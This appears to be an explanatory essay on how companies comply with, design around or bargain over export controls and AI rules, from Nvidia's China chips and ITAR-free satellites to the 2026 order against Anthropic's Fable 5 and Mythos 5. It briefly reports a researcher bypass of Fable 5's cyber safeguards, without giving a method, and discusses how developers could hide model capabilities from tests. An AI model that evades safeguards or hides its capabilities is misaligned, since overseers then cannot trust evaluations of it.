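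The committee's Republican majority said that Huang could not recall or did not know how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed or what checks it had made. The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Megaspeed raised no ‘red flags’ during customer review* (2026) reports that Nvidia lawyer Tim Teter said the company's review had found no "red flags", although Megaspeed had no revenue and its ownership was unclear.

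Those two facts matter because, under American export law, a seller "knows" that a buyer will divert goods if it is aware of a high probability of this. Investigators may infer that awareness from a deliberate failure to look. A young cloud company may have no revenue simply because it has to buy chips before it can rent them out. Unclear ownership is harder to explain away, since the seller can't tell whom it is supplying.

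Nvidia says the government never sent it an "is informed" letter about Megaspeed. Meeks has asked why the administration did not tell Nvidia about its concerns, and Senator Tim Scott has demanded a list of every such letter since the start of 2025. A warning in 2024, when the investigation began, might have stopped the sales a year earlier. It might also have alerted Megaspeed to the investigation.

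Relying on sellers to check buyers is a weak safeguard because sellers want the sale. The two companies' chief executives, who are not related, had also had a personal relationship, according to Stanciuc. These facts don't prove that Nvidia's checks were careless, but they are reasons for a regulator to want its own evidence.

Another American company, the chip-design software maker Cadence Design Systems, agreed in July 2025 to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million in connection with sales to a Chinese military university. BIS had put the university on the Entity List in 2015, but Cadence's Chinese subsidiary kept supplying it through a customer that was really the university under another name. The sales were criminal because some of the subsidiary's employees knew the customer's real identity, which they concealed from colleagues, including compliance staff.

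The government has also brought charges over smuggled chips themselves. The Commerce and Justice departments count 17 defendants in six investigations under the Trump administration, with allegations covering billions of dollars' worth of semiconductors. The departments did not say how many of the charges had ended in convictions.

BIS's remote-access rule of November 2026, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, requires data centres, foreign chip factories and chip exporters to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers. They must look for any direct or indirect ownership or control from China or another covered country, so a 49 percent stake deserves attention too. BIS also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter chip licensing, which gives governments such as Malaysia's a reason to investigate intermediaries themselves.

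Checking ownership does not show where the chips are, so investigators have to visit the data centres and compare the chips there with the seller's records. The Commerce and Justice departments have not published what their agents found when they inspected Megaspeed in June 2025.

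## Redesigning products to fall outside the rule

A manufacturer, unlike a dealer such as Megaspeed, can redesign its product so that the rule no longer covers it. A rule that sets a technical threshold, such as a maximum key length or chip speed, encourages manufacturers to make products that fall just below the threshold and keep as much as possible of what buyers want. A rule that covers anything containing certain parts encourages them to build products without those parts.

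### Export editions of encryption software

The 40-bit limit on exported encryption was a threshold of this kind. Netscape, which made the leading web browser of the mid-1990s, offered a 128-bit edition in the United States and a 40-bit edition abroad. Both editions used the same cipher and generated a 128-bit key, but the export edition sent 88 bits of the key unencrypted, so an eavesdropper had to guess only the other 40. In August 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, recovered the key to one such session in eight days on borrowed computers.

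Lotus, an IBM subsidiary, weakened its product's encryption for only one eavesdropper, the National Security Agency. The international edition of its Notes 4 office software, released in 1996, used 64-bit keys but encrypted 24 of those bits so that only the agency could read them. The agency then had to search for the other 40 bits, while anyone else had to search about 17 million (2^24) times as many keys. Lotus had announced the arrangement, but many customers did not know about it. In 1997 a Swedish newspaper reported that members of the Swedish parliament used the software.

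The government itself encouraged companies to build in a way for agencies to read encrypted messages. Altman and McGlone explain that, from the start of 1997, companies could export 56-bit products for two years if they submitted plans to develop "key recovery", which would let an agency obtain the key to a particular message. If a product already had key recovery, they could export it with keys of any length. A French company had little reason to buy software whose keys an American agency could obtain, so exporters doubted that these products would sell.

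Some exceptions for encryption products depended on what the product did, regardless of its key length. Cash machines and programs that protected only passwords, for example, fell under the Commerce Department's rules instead of the State Department's stricter munitions rules. This gave designers a reason to limit a product's functions so that they could keep its cipher strong. To detect abuse, officials asked how strong the encryption was, since unusual strength in a simple product could mean that the maker intended it for something else.

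On the whole, export editions gave the government what it wanted from the customers who bought them. The agency wanted to read foreign messages, and key length determines fairly directly how hard that is. But many companies sold the weak version at home too, which left Americans with weaker protection. Software also kept supporting the weak keys long after the rules were relaxed. In March 2015, fifteen years after the government had dropped most of the limits, researchers showed that an attacker could trick many browsers into using export-grade keys, and that about 5 million of 14 million encrypted websites still accepted them.

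### Nvidia's chips for China

With AI chips, the number in the rule was a poorer guide to what buyers could do. In August 2022 BIS told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to sell its two best AI chips, the A100 and the H100, to China. In October it published a general rule, which covered a chip only if it met two conditions:

- **Processing performance of at least 4,800.** This is the measure of speed times precision that the November 2026 rule also uses. The A100 performs 624 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, and 624 × 8 = 4,992.
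- **Links to other chips that carry at least 600 gigabytes per second.** Developers train a large model on thousands of chips at once, and the chips have to exchange results constantly. If the links are slow, the chips spend time waiting.

Nvidia could escape the rule by selling chips that failed either condition, and it chose to slow the links between chips. It announced the A800 in November 2022 and the H800 the following March. Each kept the full processing performance of the chip it replaced, but its links ran at 400 gigabytes per second. Adding the connection to the rest of the computer brought the total to 464 for the A800 and 528 for the H800, both below the rule's threshold of 600. The rule also covered chips that a buyer could reprogram to reach 600, but Nvidia said that nobody could program the A800 to exceed the limit.

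| Chip | Processing performance | Link speed (GB/s) | Performance per mm² | October 2022 rule | October 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Covered | Covered |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | Outside | Covered |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | 19.4 | Covered | Covered |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | 19.4 | Outside | Covered |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | Outside | Outside |

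Good engineers were largely able to work around the slower links. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s. According to its technical report, it reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip, about 15 percent, to manage communication between servers. This was a modest loss, since the H800 was otherwise nearly as good as the banned version.

BIS rewrote the rule in October 2023 and dropped the link condition, which brought the A800 and H800 under the rule because their processing performance exceeded 4,800. It also added a measure called performance density, which is processing performance divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. Without this measure, a seller could avoid the 4,800 threshold by splitting a banned chip into smaller ones. If a maker split an A100, with an area of 826 square millimetres, into three equal chips, each would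 have a performance of only 1,664, but the density would still be about 6.0. The new rule therefore also banned unlicensed sales to China of any data-centre chip with a performance of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92.

Exporters had to report some chips that fell below the ban's thresholds to BIS before shipping them, so that BIS could decide whether to require a licence. This applied to chips with a performance of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a performance of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

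Nvidia designed the H20 to fall below both parts of the band. The chip performs 148 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives 148 × 16 = 2,368, just under 2,400. Its area is 814 square millimetres, so its density is 2,368 ÷ 814 = 2.9, just under 3.2. Nvidia also made a Chinese edition of a gaming card, the RTX 4090, with about a tenth less performance, because cards not meant for data centres stayed outside the rule if their performance was below 4,800.

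The H20 had about 15 percent of the H100's processing performance, so a laboratory would need nearly seven of them to match one H100's arithmetic. But BIS no longer limited the speed of links between chips, so Nvidia restored the links to the H100's speed and gave the H20 faster memory than the H100. Memory speed matters a great deal for inference, because a chip has to read the model's weights again for each new word or part of a word it generates. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in November 2023 that the H20 would be more than 20 percent faster than the H100 at running large language models.

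The rule thus limited the chips' usefulness for training but left inference largely unrestricted. Inference became more important over the next year, as developers built models that reason at length before answering. The reduced chip was almost as good as the original for serving these models to millions of users.

Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, warned chipmakers in December 2023 that if they redesigned a chip around a particular line, "I'm going to control it the very next day". Sixteen months passed before the government told Nvidia, in April 2025, that it needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any chip that matched its memory speed or link speed. By then Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s in a single quarter. The government began granting licences that August. Under a January 2026 rule, BIS considers some faster chips for China case by case, with limits on memory speed as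 well as processing performance.

Delay is worth a lot to a seller even when it expects the state to respond. Nvidia's A800 and H800 chips were legal to export to China for less than a year, but Chinese companies that bought them in that time kept them. A firm deciding whether to redesign a product has to compare the cost of the new version with the profit from about a year of sales. Nvidia could earn that profit by modifying chips it had already developed.

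### Satellites built without American parts

Satellite makers faced a rule about what their products contained. According to Mahon's U.S. Army War College paper, *The International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2008), satellites moved between the two American control systems several times. The State Department controlled them as munitions until 1992, when President George H. W. Bush transferred the simpler commercial communications satellites to the Commerce Department. President Clinton transferred the remaining commercial ones in 1996.

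Around that time, two Chinese rockets carrying American-built satellites failed. The manufacturers helped the Chinese launch company find out why, partly because insurers wanted an explanation. The State Department objected that the findings could improve China's ballistic missiles. Boeing (which had bought one of the manufacturers, Hughes), Lockheed Martin and Loral eventually agreed to pay a total of $65 million. Congress blamed the lighter controls, and a law that took effect in 1999 put all satellites back under the State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR).

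An American part under ITAR stays controlled after a foreign company builds it into something else, but the Commerce Department's ordinary rules usually disregard a small share of American content in a foreign product. The United States has an arms embargo on China, so one American component could prevent a French satellite from flying on a Chinese rocket, which was often the cheapest way into orbit. A manufacturer that replaced every such component with a European one would avoid both the embargo and the licensing delays. The French company Alcatel Space began marketing an "ITAR-free" satellite in 2002.

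#### How much business American firms lost

American manufacturers lost market share after 1999, but estimates of the loss range from about a third to two-thirds of their original share. A 2007 survey led by the Air Force Research Laboratory put the American share of satellite manufacturing at 63 percent in 1996–98 and 41 percent in 2002–05. The Space Review's *The effects of export control on the space industry* reports a fall from 83 to 50 percent for commercial communications satellites. Another figure in the reform debate was a fall from about 75 to 25 percent.

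Much of the difference probably comes from what each count includes. Governments usually buy their military satellites at home, so the American share looks steadier in a count that includes them than in one limited to satellites that companies compete to sell. The years chosen matter too, since a few large satellites can change a year's share. None of the counts measures the effect of the rule, because each only compares the share before the rule with the share after it.

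The Space Review reports that Alcatel's market share rose from about 10 percent in 1998 to over 20 percent in 2004, but its ITAR-free satellites, built without American parts, may not have contributed to the rise. If the share measures revenue, they contributed nothing, because manufacturers record revenue in the year of launch and the first ITAR-free satellite to fly on a Chinese rocket did so in April 2005. If the share measures new orders, they may have contributed some of the rise.

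Some customers left American manufacturers because they feared delay. In 2003 Arabsat, an Arab satellite operator, ordered two satellites from the European company Astrium instead of its usual supplier, Lockheed Martin. Telesat of Canada also chose Astrium after tiring of the paperwork. No Chinese operator bought a satellite subject to the American rules in the years after 1999. American firms declined to bid for some contracts, such as South Korea's Koreasat 5, a satellite with both military and civil uses. The Space Review estimates the total loss at between $2.5 billion and $6 billion, but part of that estimate comes from conversations with satellite executives, who had an interest in a high number.

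Government surveys estimated smaller losses. In the 2007 survey, companies reported losing $2.35 billion of foreign sales over four years, or about $590 million a year. A later survey by BIS estimated the loss for 2009–12 at between $988 million and $2 billion, or $250–500 million a year. Of the companies that answered its question about the rules' effects, 257 said that foreign organisations had designed out American products or avoided buying them, and 223 said that foreign firms had started to offer ITAR-free ones. Only 23 said that the rules had led American firms to move production or research abroad.

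#### Was the label a myth?

*The Myth of “ITAR-Free”* (Hoffner 2020), a commentary for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, makes the fullest case against the usual story. Hoffner notes that studies of the decline usually stop before 2009, when the American share was already recovering. By 2013 it had reached 69 percent, higher than before the change, even though satellites were still under ITAR.

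Hoffner also blames the telecoms downturn for much of the fall. The dot-com crash and the 2001 recession bankrupted the satellite operators Iridium and Globalstar, and Teledesic cancelled a large planned constellation. The Space Review reports that the downturn hit American manufacturers harder than their rivals. Europe and China also had their own reasons to build space industries, and China launched the first test satellite for its own navigation system in 2000.

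He also objects to the baseline. Satellites often take three years or more from order to launch, so the revenue of 1996–98 came largely from satellites ordered in the early 1990s, when ITAR still applied. This is a good reason not to treat 63 percent as the American share under light controls, although the simpler commercial satellites had begun moving to the Commerce Department in 1992, which weakens the objection. The delay also makes the later figures fit the critics' account fairly well, since satellites launched in 2002–05 were mostly ordered after Congress had acted.

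The ITAR-free label turned out to be partly false. Hoffner reports that the State Department investigated the Spacebus 4000, the most profitable satellite sold under the label by Thales Alenia Space, which had taken over Alcatel's satellite business. The department found that the satellite had always contained controlled American parts, which several American suppliers had sold without licences. It later fined some of them, including Aeroflex of New York. Customers thought the French manufacturer was lawfully avoiding the rules, but its product had depended on American suppliers breaking them. By 2013 Thales Alenia Space had abandoned the ITAR-free line.

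Hoffner's evidence makes it hard to believe that ITAR-free satellites drove American firms out of the market, but the controls may still have reduced their sales. Although the American share recovered under ITAR, it might have been even higher without the rule, and some of the recovery may reflect Pentagon orders if the 2013 figure includes military satellites. Most likely, American firms lost most of their Chinese business and some orders from friendly countries because of ITAR, while the downturn caused much of the rest of the fall.

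#### The reform of 2014

The label had more influence in Washington than in the satellite market. In 2010, Defense Secretary Robert Gates complained that European manufacturers used their freedom from American controls as a selling point. According to a timeline from the Commerce Department's Office of Space Commerce, President Obama ordered a review of export controls in August 2009 and signed a law repealing the 1999 requirement in January 2013. Most of the new rules took effect on November 10, 2014, and commercial communications satellites became dual-use items again.

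Hoffner attributes the reform to other pressures as well. Pentagon spending on space was falling, so American manufacturers needed commercial customers more, and Congress accepted the change because it kept the embargo on China. American satellites still could not go to China, and neither could foreign satellites with any American content. The reform helped American firms with customers in Canada or the Gulf, whose main worry was delay. But a manufacturer that wanted to use a Chinese rocket still had to leave out American parts, which was the original reason for building ITAR-free satellites.

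### Training-compute thresholds in AI law

Laws on frontier AI also rely on a technical number, the count of operations used to train a model. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes two thresholds. Under the EU AI Act, the developer of a model trained with more than 10^25 operations must normally evaluate it, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report on models above 10^26. At the end of 2024, about 20 models appeared to exceed the European threshold, and no known model exceeded the American one.

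California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both still use the higher figure, 10^26, to decide which models count as frontier models, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026). Legislators chose compute because developers can calculate it before training and more compute has generally produced more capable models. Scholars have found gaps in such thresholds.

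In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that some of these models set performance records. An outsider might suspect that the company was designing models to stay under that threshold, as Nvidia designed the H20 to stay under US export limits.

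Efficiency is a better explanation for the low figures. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, attributes them to rapid progress in algorithms, which lets developers get more capability from each operation. Suppose, for illustration, that this progress cuts the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year. A capability that took 3 × 10^26 operations to reach in one year would take 10^26 the next and about 3 × 10^25 the year after. A threshold fixed between the first and last of these figures would cover a model with that capability in the first year but not by the third, even if no developer had tried to avoid the rule. Developers also have ordinary reasons to use less compute, because what they save in one training run is available for experiments and customers.

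If developers were aiming for the threshold, their models would use close to 10^26 operations, just as the H20 reached 98.7 percent of the performance limit it was designed around. Anthropic says many of its models used far fewer, and a company merely avoiding the rule would have no reason to leave so much of its allowance unused. According to 机器之心, Anthropic has also asked since June 2026 for the threshold to be lowered to 10^25, which would bring more of its own models under the law.

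This evidence is limited because Anthropic did not publish a figure for each model, so outsiders cannot check whether some of them cluster just under 10^26. Its claim covers only "most" models, and in a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov guesses that the largest, Mythos and Fable, used more. If he is right, keeping the other models under the line would also have gained the company little in California, where training a single model above it makes a company a frontier developer.

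Lowering the threshold has its own drawback. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objected on November 30 that a 10^25 line could burden smaller developers and help the richest laboratories. He put the leading models at roughly 10^27 operations, a hundred times higher. Anthropic's disclosure four days later suggests that the gap is much smaller for many of the best models. But a line low enough to catch efficient frontier models will also catch less capable ones from developers who use compute less efficiently.

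OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that laboratories pace their work by pretraining loss instead. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so lower is better. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) replies that this loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns to solve problems by trial and reward. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 but scored 137 on Anthropic's index of general capability, against 149 for o3. A limit on loss could therefore have stopped the weaker model and allowed the stronger one. Radar Digital cautions that the companies tested their models under different conditions, but GPT-4.5 and o3 are both OpenAI's models.

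Kaplan also warns that a limit on loss could push laboratories towards heavier reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier, and that developers could easily make their loss look worse. Customers do not pay for a low loss, so a developer could raise it at almost no commercial cost, much as Nvidia gave up link speed that its buyers could manage without. Broad capability tests are harder to escape. To lower its score, a developer would have to sell a worse product or hide what the model can do, and auditors with access to the company would have a reasonable chance of finding out.

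## Compliance, over-compliance and bargaining

Huawei, Nvidia and Alcatel drew attention because they found ways around a rule. BIS decides tens of thousands of licence applications a year, but a company that applies and waits for the answer draws no attention. Well-known cases therefore make evasion look more common than it is. Firms also obey rules that do not bind them, give up more than a rule requires, withhold products from some markets and negotiate with the state.

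### The recombinant-DNA guidelines

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it in bacteria. Some of them feared that an altered microbe might escape and cause disease, and in 1974 a group led by Paul Berg of Stanford University asked colleagues to pause certain experiments. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American biomedical research, issued guidelines that prohibited a few kinds of experiment and set a containment level for each of the others.

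The NIH could enforce the guidelines only by withholding grants, so companies spending their own money could legally ignore them. Members of Congress introduced bills to close this gap, but none passed. The large drug companies said they would follow the guidelines anyway. In 1980 the NIH set up a voluntary review procedure that protected companies' trade secrets. The guidelines restricted work with more than ten litres of culture, which seriously hindered manufacturing. Eli Lilly, which planned to sell human insulin made by bacteria, asked the NIH for permission to use larger volumes and received it that year.

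The companies had practical reasons to obey. They wanted to avoid a stricter law, and in December 1978 the Food and Drug Administration announced plans to require proof of compliance from firms seeking approval for products made this way. A drug company would need that agency's approval sooner or later, whereas authors who took part in the voluntary review of cryptography papers needed nothing further from the government. Obeying the guidelines also became easier from 1978 onwards, because the NIH relaxed them as no evidence of danger appeared.

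Some companies still arranged their work to avoid the strictest rules. Genentech, which developed the insulin bacteria for Lilly, worked with academic partners who assembled the insulin gene from chemicals. The tightest containment rules covered genes copied from human cells, so the team could use an ordinary laboratory. A rival Harvard team that wanted to use natural human DNA had to take its experiment to a high-security laboratory at Porton Down in England. Nobody knows how closely companies followed the rest of the guidelines, because the NIH had no power to inspect private laboratories.

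### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic received a binding order in June 2026 and gave up more than it required. On June 2 President Trump signed a separate executive order setting up a voluntary framework for developers to share advanced models with the government up to 30 days before release. A week later Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic supplied it only to a small group of trusted organisations that defend computer systems. The government then learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards.

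On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies it as an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on a single firm. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report republished by News Times (2026). Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

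Anthropic switched off both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Its other models stayed available. The shutdown was a clear case of over-compliance because the letter still allowed Americans to use both models.

Asking users for a passport at login would not have solved the problem. Greenberg Traurig notes that many people reach a model indirectly, through a sales platform or programming tool another company has built on it. An American software firm might pass Anthropic a request from an engineer in Toronto, or from an Indian citizen in its own office, and Anthropic would see only the firm's account.

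Even a good nationality check would have left Anthropic at risk of penalties. If a million people passed and the check was wrong about one in a thousand of them, Anthropic would have made at least 1,000 unlicensed exports. The export statute allows a civil penalty of $300,000 or more per violation, even for an honest mistake, so the maximum would be at least $300 million. BIS rarely seeks anything close to the maximum, but a company already in dispute with the government could hardly count on leniency. Switching the models off cost Anthropic some American sales, but many of those customers could use its older models instead.

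#### The dispute over the reasons

Officials blamed Anthropic's attitude as well as its product. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports the administration's view that Amazon had raised concerns and Anthropic had failed to respond seriously. Lawrence's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) reports that a senior official cited the company's "recklessness". Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026) traces the export control order to a phone call from Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). He also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order beforehand, and said the law did not require them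 to.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) calls the order a misunderstanding. The company said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness, that no developer could make a model perfectly resistant to such bypasses, and that applying the same standard to everyone would halt all new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process enacted by Congress. It later found in tests that several less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could reproduce what Amazon had reported.

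If a Chinese model could already do the same things, the order kept very little from foreign attackers in this case. This is the old foreign-availability argument. But Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws, and Fable 5 differed from it only in its safeguards. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* reports that Amazon's findings had convinced officials that more serious bypasses would soon follow. Officials could reasonably worry about that, but the published evidence does not show that the danger was imminent enough to justify cutting off every foreign user at a few hours' notice.

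Outside critics faulted both the government and Anthropic. Alex Stamos, a Stanford security expert who works for an AI security company, reviewed an analysis of the Amazon research and saw no risk beyond those posed by other public models. He told reporters that almost nobody in his industry believed the order had a factual basis, according to ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration under President George W. Bush, criticised "ad hoc, transactional policymaking" and noted that the same bureau was letting advanced chips go to China. The investor David Sacks, a Trump adviser, blamed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for alarming Washington in April by more or less saying that he had built a cyber weapon. Sacks had a point, since a company that warns officials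 about its own model should expect them to act.

#### Whether access is an export

Anthropic obeyed an order that it might have beaten in court. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the legal question. The order relied on the deemed export rule for access inside the United States, and that rule applies only when technology or source code is released. Fable 5 users get answers to their requests but never see the model's weights, design or source code. BIS has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules, and it stated in 2016 that merely potential access to technology is not a release.

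The government's best reply is that distillation lets a rival extract some of the technology from the model's answers. The essay responds that the deemed export rule covers source code, which programmers write, but not object code, the version a computer runs, even though an engineer can laboriously reconstruct source code from it. By the same reasoning, the essay argues, the possibility of distillation should not make an answer a release. The essay also calls it odd that Lutnick relied on a regulation about military-intelligence users in a few countries, including Russia and China, for an order covering all foreign nationals.

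These arguments seem strong for users inside the United States, but they do not help a foreign employee who handles the weights directly. No court had settled the question when the order arrived. Another company, Legion Legaltech, challenged the order in a Washington court on June 23, but Anthropic chose to negotiate. American judges had twice refused to suspend the sanctions on Dresser (France) while its case was pending, so a company that needs its product back quickly can expect little from a lawsuit.

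#### How the restrictions ended

On June 26 Lutnick wrote that talks with Anthropic had "yielded significant progress". He dropped the licence requirement for supplying Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff, but reserved the right to change the list at any time. Fable 5, the safer version, stayed blocked for four more days, probably because it was open to the public, whereas officials could name every organisation using Mythos 5.

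He lifted the remaining restrictions on June 30 in a letter to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer (quoted in Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Access to Fable 5 returned the next day.

In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier for the product. This small AI system screens requests, and Anthropic says it blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. It also blocks more harmless programming requests than before. Anthropic deliberately sets such systems to block some requests that are probably innocent, because it cannot identify the dangerous ones exactly. Over-compliance therefore continued on a smaller scale after the order ended, affecting programmers and security staff with legitimate work. Anthropic reports that the Commerce Department's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation,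 tested both versions and judged them extraordinarily strong.

The company also published four commitments:

- It will give government testers earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and assign its own engineers to help.
- It will tell officials promptly about significant bypasses and patterns of misuse, and show them its threat reports before publication.
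- It will set up dedicated teams for joint research with the government and supply computing power for it.
- It will work with the government and competitors on a shared, voluntary security standard.

Anthropic says some of this continued existing work, including nearly two years of pre-release testing with the government, so it is hard to say how much of it resulted from the order. The commitments appear in a blog post, and Anthropic could presumably change them without breaking any law. But Kessler told the House committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary framework, and a company that has already lost its newest models once, even briefly, is likely to take that seriously.

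Representative Gregory Meeks complained at the same hearing that the government increasingly makes policy through private letters to individual companies. Anthropic similarly called for rules that apply equally to every frontier developer. It had a commercial interest in such rules, because the order bound Anthropic but left its competitors free to sell.

### OpenAI's approved customers

OpenAI complied before anyone publicly ordered it to. Dent's *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release* (2026) reported on June 5 that the company would follow the voluntary framework. On June 26, the day of Lutnick's partial retreat on Mythos 5, OpenAI announced that it was limiting its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at the administration's request. At first, only about 20 government-approved customers could use it. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved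 customers* (2026) quotes the company's objection that such a process should not become "the long-term default". OpenAI expected to release the model more widely within weeks.

OpenAI judged that the model did not cross the company's risk threshold, and the framework promised by the executive order was still unfinished. The company nonetheless gave up most of its launch sales for a time, and neither side has disclosed any legal duty to do so. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had seen Anthropic lose two models overnight, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had spoken to Lutnick about the release two days before the announcement. "Voluntary" describes this decision poorly, though OpenAI also said that it was uncertain about the new model's risks and wanted a phased release.

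Unlike a nationality rule, the arrangement let officials judge each customer, and OpenAI did not have to guess who was foreign. But customers who were left out had no published criteria to meet and nobody to appeal to. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman and co-author of a bill to regulate AI, objected that appointees were deciding "who's in and who's out" without a law authorizing it.

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, has less to bargain with. It helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the June launch. By September, Kelly (2026) was reporting in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that neither company would give the institute access to its new models, and that Anthropic had declined twice within a month. British testing depends on the companies' consent. The reports do not establish why they withheld access, but neither company had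 to fear that Britain would block a launch in its largest market.

### Models withheld from Europe

A firm can also comply by not selling, as Apple and Meta did when they withheld some AI models from Europe. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a 2026 paper from the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), counts how often this happened. It covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026, and compares the release dates in each market with the American ones.

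| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Releases delayed or withheld, all four companies | 11% | 7% |
| Releases delayed or withheld, Meta only | about 26% | about 15% |
| Longest wait for the top-ranked model of the day | 71 days | none |

The 71-day delay, the most serious one, affected only the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. European software developers could use the model through its programming interface from the first day.

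GovAI found 68 delays and non-releases. That total apparently counts the two markets separately, since 11 percent of 375 models is about 41 and 7 percent is about 26, so a model held back from both markets counts twice. If so, the companies released on time in about 91 percent of the 750 combinations of model and market.

Using public sources, GovAI tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation and nine mainly to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or an unfinished product. Data-protection law was the main regulatory barrier, especially where companies had trained on personal data, and features involving images, sound or live video met more obstacles than text features. Because the EU and the UK have similar data-protection laws, GovAI attributes the EU's higher figure to more aggressive enforcement and slower guidance on how the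 law applies to language models.

The weakest part of the study is its attribution of delays to regulation. A company that dislikes a rule has a reason to blame it for a delay, and public sources often repeat what the company said. The researchers call regulation the primary cause, not necessarily the only one, and their report has not been formally peer reviewed. The comparison with America also misses models that a company changed or held back everywhere to satisfy European law. The count of releases gives a minor model the same weight as a flagship and leaves out Apple and every Chinese developer. These problems cast little doubt on the release dates, which are easier to check than companies' motives.

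The sample also provides little evidence about the EU AI Act. GovAI found no strong evidence that the Act had delayed anything, but its duties for general-purpose models began only in August 2025, and the EU could not enforce them until August 2026, after the data end. Markeviciute (2026), in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*, expects the Act's effects to appear in the coming years. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* examines early compliance with one of those duties, which is to publish a summary of the data used to train a model. A company can meet this duty on paper and still tell readers little. Google, for example, had published a single document for a whole family of models that it had trained in different ways, while Anthropic and Mistral had written separate ones.

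Delays became rarer over time, and the researchers found none for publicly released models in the first five months of 2026. Companies may have built better legal departments, and regulators had clarified what they expected. Meta's dealings with the Irish data-protection regulator show that withholding can be a stage in a negotiation. In June 2024, at the regulator's request, Meta paused its plans to train models on Europeans' public posts, and it withheld its AI assistant from the EU. It launched the assistant there in March 2025 and began the training two months later, after giving users a way to object.

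The same thing happened with video tools. In January 2025, Fortune (2025) presented the absence of OpenAI's video generator, Sora, from the EU and UK as a sign of European decline. OpenAI launched it in both at the end of February, less than three months after the American release.

### Threats to leave, and lobbying

OpenAI had learned early that it could withdraw from a European country and return. In March 2023 Italy's data-protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. It restored the service four weeks later, after adding clearer privacy notices, an age check, and a form for opting out of having one's data used for training.

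On May 16, 2023, Altman told a US Senate committee that he favoured licences for the most powerful models. Eight days later, in London, he criticised the EU's draft AI Act and said that OpenAI would try to comply but would "cease operating" in Europe if it could not. Thierry Breton, then the EU's industry commissioner, replied that the rules were not open to bargaining. On May 26 Altman wrote on Twitter that OpenAI had no plans to leave Europe.

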